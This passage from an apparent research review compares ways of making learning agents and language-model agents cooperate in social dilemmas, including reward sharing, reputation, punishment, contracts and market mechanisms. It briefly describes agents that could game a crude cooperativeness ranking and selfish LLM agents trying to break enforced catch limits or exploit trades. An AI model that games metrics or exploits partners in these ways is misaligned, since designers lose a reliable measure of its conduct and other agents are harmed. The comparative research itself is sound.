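Like inequity aversion, the reward networks needed information about what every player had received. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) suggests that social rewards do not have to depend on this information. Agents that could not see others' rewards had collective returns within a sixth of those of agents that could. They did much better on Nash welfare, a measure based on the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which falls sharply if any agent gets almost nothing. With inequity aversion, for example, they scored 270, compared with 178 for the agents that could see others' rewards. With a preference for a particular division of rewards, similar to the one McKee and colleagues used, the scores were 210 and 65.

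Matchmaking needed a reliable measure of cooperativeness, and the measure in Harvest was crude. It ranked agents with lower returns as more cooperative, so an agent that picked 100 apples and took one hit from the beam, for a return of 50, ranked as more cooperative than an agent that picked 60 and took none. In Cleanup, an agent that understood the ranking could improve its rank by cleaning where it did no good. The agents had no reason to do this because learning gave them no incentive to seek better partners, but more capable agents might.

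The evolutionary process is another limitation. It ran games in 500 copies of the world at once, and someone had to compare the results and decide which rewards to copy. Separate owners of agents would have no obvious reason to accept this, particularly in the shared version, which replaced rewards based on the whole group's results. Wang and colleagues also did not introduce selfish newcomers after training or remove the reward networks, so the experiment shows which combinations produced cooperation but not how long cooperation would last after either change.

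### Reputation compared with introspection

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, compared a reputation system with an intrinsic reward, separately and together. In each game, two deep Q-learners had 4 coins each and either kept them or put them in a pot. The game multiplied the pot by a factor f and split it equally. The factor varied, and agents saw it only with some random error. Three values show how much it changes the game:

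| Factor | Both contribute | Only one contributes (contributor, other) | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 each | 1, 5 | 4 each |
| 1.5 | 6 each | 3, 7 | 4 each |
| 3.5 | 14 each | 7, 11 | 4 each |

Only the middle row is a social dilemma. Contributing wastes coins at 0.5 and is always the better choice at 3.5.

The reputation system used the stern judging norm. The intrinsic reward, which Anastassacos and colleagues had used before, mixes an agent's payoff with what it would earn against a copy of itself. At a factor of 1.5, contributing loses the agent 1 coin in the actual game but adds 2 coins to the imagined one, since two copies get 6 each by contributing and 4 each by keeping their coins. If the actual game has weight α, contributing is better when 2(1 − α) > α, or α < 2/3. At a factor of 0.5, two copies do better by keeping their coins, so this reward, unlike a fixed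 bonus for contributing, doesn't encourage agents to cooperate when cooperating is wasteful.

Uncertainty about the factor made agents cooperate less in the games where cooperation would have helped them. Each remedy counteracted this on its own. Together, they brought agents closer to the best behaviour in games where contributing was wasteful, particularly when some agents had a fixed policy of following the norm. In games where everyone gained by contributing, the intrinsic reward helped mainly when no agents had such a policy.

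This is a fairer comparison than the one in Cleanup and Harvest, because each remedy was tested alone and both worked. However, the judge that assigned reputations used the true factor, while the agents had only a noisy estimate of it. The reputation system therefore had better information than the agents using the intrinsic reward.

The combination had a larger effect in the 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. Reputation alone failed, but it worked with only a few fixed reciprocators once the other agents also had the intrinsic reward.

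### Reward mixing compared with punishment

Tang and colleagues also compared their punishment method, APC, with D3C, in which agents gradually learn how much of one another's reward to count as their own. The D3C agents could punish too. The results depended on the world:

- **Coin:** D3C agents learned to leave one another's coins alone, but more slowly than APC agents did.
- **Snow clearing:** Both kinds of agent learned to clear the snow, and APC agents learned faster.
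- **Stag Hunt:** D3C agents often waited until the last few steps and missed the chance to hunt together. An agent left the game once it had hunted, and could then no longer share in what others caught later.
- **Foraging:** D3C agents did worse than ordinary selfish learners. In this world, some agents could pick a forbidden berry worth 4 points instead of an ordinary one worth 3, which permanently lowered the value of the ordinary berries to 1.

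The Stag Hunt result shows that sharing rewards can give agents a new reason to do nothing. The comparison still doesn't settle which remedy is better, because APC agents could not choose whether to punish, and the collective returns leave out the reward they lost by punishing. Giving agents an ordinary punishing action, which is the purer form of environment redesign, usually failed.

### Smaller groups or more sharing?

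*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* offers a way to compare the two remedies within one game. In Harvest, selfish groups of four maintained the apples and groups of seven did not. A designer with seven agents could therefore limit the group to four or make all seven share their rewards. Sharing had to go a long way before it worked:

| Share of its own reward that each agent kept | Average collective return | Standard deviation |
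|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |

At 46% and 33%, the outcomes varied greatly between training runs. Limiting the group requires no agreement about rewards or change to the agents' goals, but it excludes three agents. Sharing lets all seven take part if they are willing to give up 71% of what they collect, though they get most of that back as shares of what the others collect.

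### When a contract cannot cover everything

The clearest recent comparison uses language models. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) tested five models as three kinds of agent. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own payoff, prosocial agents were told to maximise the group's total, and base agents were given neither instruction. The researchers also varied the rules, so that agents had no contract, an unenforced agreement, or a contract enforced by a computer program.

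The games were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt with an added complication. Each agent chose how much effort to make as well as whether to cooperate, and a contract could not depend on effort because nobody could observe it. The scores below are averages across the models, and 100 means the best joint outcome:

| Game | Contract | Selfish | Base | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
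| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt | None | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag Hunt | Not enforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag Hunt | Enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

With an enforced contract, agents cooperated in 82% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in the Stag Hunt, but often made little effort. Suppose two agents are writing software together, and careless work saves an agent 2 points but reduces its partner's payoff by 3. If the contract can enforce only the delivery of each agent's part, a selfish agent has no reason to be careful. A prosocial agent, which values both payoffs equally, is careful because its partner would lose more than it would save. When the researchers removed the choice of effort, the advantage of prosocial agents under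 an enforced contract fell to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues also prove that in some environments no mechanism can close the gap between selfish play and the best outcome. The proof assumes that, under every available mechanism, the best outcome is sometimes not an equilibrium for selfish agents, and the gap follows almost immediately from this assumption. The proof helps show where contracts fail, but the important question is how often real situations meet the assumption. Situations with hidden effort are a plausible example.

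In a fishing simulation, the most prosocial setting raised the total catch by about 120 units over the least prosocial one. Unenforced agreements raised it by about 30, while enforced contracts did not raise it at all. Agents wrote catch limits well below what the lake could sustain and rarely corrected them, renegotiating in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, although the program blocked them.

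These results favour prosocial agents, but the comparison is uneven. The prosocial agents were prompted to care only about the group, which is the strongest possible form of the reward remedy, so their near-perfect scores mostly show that the models followed instructions. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a learner would acquire such a goal or keep it under pressure to earn more for its owner. Without instructions, four of the five models played almost as if they gave no weight to the group's total.

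Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one defecting agent can make a prosocial group collapse. A redesigned environment can be harder to exploit. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which 18 selfish language-model agents each produced one good and had to trade for two others. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other agent's goods without delivering its own. They compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds, while the number of hostile agents rose from 0 to 4, 8 and then 16.

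Mediation, in which agents could hand a trade to a neutral program, worked best. The researchers then replaced the simple attackers with language models and improved the attackers' prompts over six versions. The best attack lowered the honest agents' returns by 13.3%, but the market kept working. This is one of the few tests in which hostile agents arrive after cooperation has begun. But it included no prosocial agents for comparison, and the agents did not learn by updating their weights.

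### More cooperation or more welfare?

A remedy may produce more cooperation and still leave the group worse off. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* compares peer rewards with peer punishment in a model where both are possible at once. The model places 10,000 players on a grid, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and others cooperate and also give up some of their payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Players copy neighbours who earn more, so the model is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

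Peer punishment raised cooperation most, while peer reward was better for welfare, which is the total payoff minus any spending by a central institution. Welfare differs because punishment lowers the payoffs of both players. If a player gives up 0.6 points to change another's payoff by 3, a reward adds 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points to the group's total, and a punishment removes 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

Rewarding cooperators is harder to sustain, however. In a well-mixed population where a share y defects, a punisher earns 0.6y less per interaction than an ordinary cooperator, and a rewarder earns 0.6(1 − y) less. When 10% of players defect, the punisher loses 0.06 and the rewarder loses 0.54. As cooperation spreads, the punisher's loss shrinks and the rewarder's grows. For the same reason, the central planner of Baumann and colleagues intervened less when it moved from bonuses to fines.

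In the same model, an outside institution that paid ordinary cooperators made almost no difference, because the payments did nothing to restrain defectors. Paying the players that punished or rewarded others raised both cooperation and welfare. Among penalties, only fining defectors reliably helped, while fining the punishers drove cooperation almost to zero.

None of these policies eliminated defectors. When punishing or rewarding lowered a player's own payoff by 0.6 and changed another player's by only 0.4 or 1, cooperation disappeared under all of them. Even when the change was 3, fewer than a quarter of players cooperated under the best policy of fines, down from three quarters at the start. Peer reward and peer punishment both change the game but not the players' goals, so the study compares two kinds of environment redesign.

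### Does changing the reward solve the dilemma or remove it?

Some researchers object to reward shaping in principle. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, argue that methods that avoid constant defection in complex worlds rely heavily on reward shaping, which "blurs the line" between the social dilemma and the method for solving it. For example, two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma that value both payoffs equally cooperate because they no longer face a dilemma, so their behaviour doesn't show that selfish agents can learn to cooperate.

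The objection matters to anyone studying what selfish learners can do, but less to a designer who controls every agent and only wants a good outcome. It also applies to some forms of environment redesign, since a rule that subtracts 3 points for every defection removes the dilemma just as thoroughly.

Khan and colleagues instead use a shaper that keeps its ordinary reward, like the one in the language-model experiments. In a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 22.4 points per episode and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two ordinary learners. But in the Coin Game, the shaper earned 4.6 while its partner lost 3.4. Leaving the reward unchanged avoids the objection, but a selfish shaper may exploit its partner.

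Contracts between agents fall between the two remedies. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) lets one agent propose payments that depend on what agents do, and any agent can veto the proposal. A contract therefore changes what each agent earns only if the agents, who remain selfish, accept it. This answers much of the objection, provided that someone can verify the actions and enforce the payments.

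Tewolde and colleagues defend mechanisms on similar grounds. A suitable mechanism can support cooperation even among perfectly selfish agents, so an owner can pursue its own interests without undermining the group. Prosocial agents can do the right thing even where no rule applies, as in the games with hidden effort, but their owners may have a reason to make them less generous.

Another argument for changing the environment is that it may shape what agents come to want. Rewarding agents for others' success is probably the more direct way to teach cooperation. But such agents may still learn to accumulate resources, which are useful for helping others as well as oneself, and to beat rivals if training rewards it. A different training environment might discourage these habits, for example by dividing work so that agents succeed only by relying on one another. Similarly, people may have become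 altruistic partly because cooperators tended to meet other cooperators. This analogy gives the argument some support, but the experiments with Cleanup and Harvest did not examine what their agents would want in other environments, and habits learned in a simulation may not carry over to new situations.

### Comparing the remedies

Built-in rewards require access to the agents, while matchmaking, reputations and central fines require control of the place where the agents meet. In the last column, "not tested" means that no experiment discussed here removed the remedy after agents had learned to cooperate under it.

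| Remedy | Who must adopt it | What someone must observe | Exposure to selfish newcomers | Cost to collective return | What remains after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in guilt or altruism | Much of the group | Usually others' rewards | High | None directly | Not tested |
| Built-in envy | One agent in five was enough in Harvest | Others' rewards | Lower, because envious agents fine them | Large losses to fines | Not tested |
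| Shared evolved reward | Every player in the game | Others' recent rewards | Not tested | Few fines in Harvest | Not tested |
| Binding reward sharing | Everyone who signs | Everyone's rewards | High if newcomers can refuse to sign | None, because rewards only change hands | Not tested |
| Central bonuses and fines | A planner with authority over all players | Players' moves | Low in principle, because the rules cover newcomers | Fines are small once most players cooperate | Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt and nearly vanished in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
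| Partner selection | Whoever runs the matching | Partners' recent moves | Moderate, because a defector may still choose a cooperator | None directly | Not tested |
| Reputation | A judge, and enough agents that use its labels | Moves and labels | Low once enough agents treat defectors differently | None directly | Not tested |
| Assortative matchmaking | Whoever runs the matching, plus agents with suitable rewards | An honest measure of cooperativeness | High if newcomers can fake the measure | None directly | Not tested |
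| Peer punishment | Enough agents that keep punishing | Who defected | Lower while punishers remain active | Usually losses for the target and often for the punisher | Not tested |
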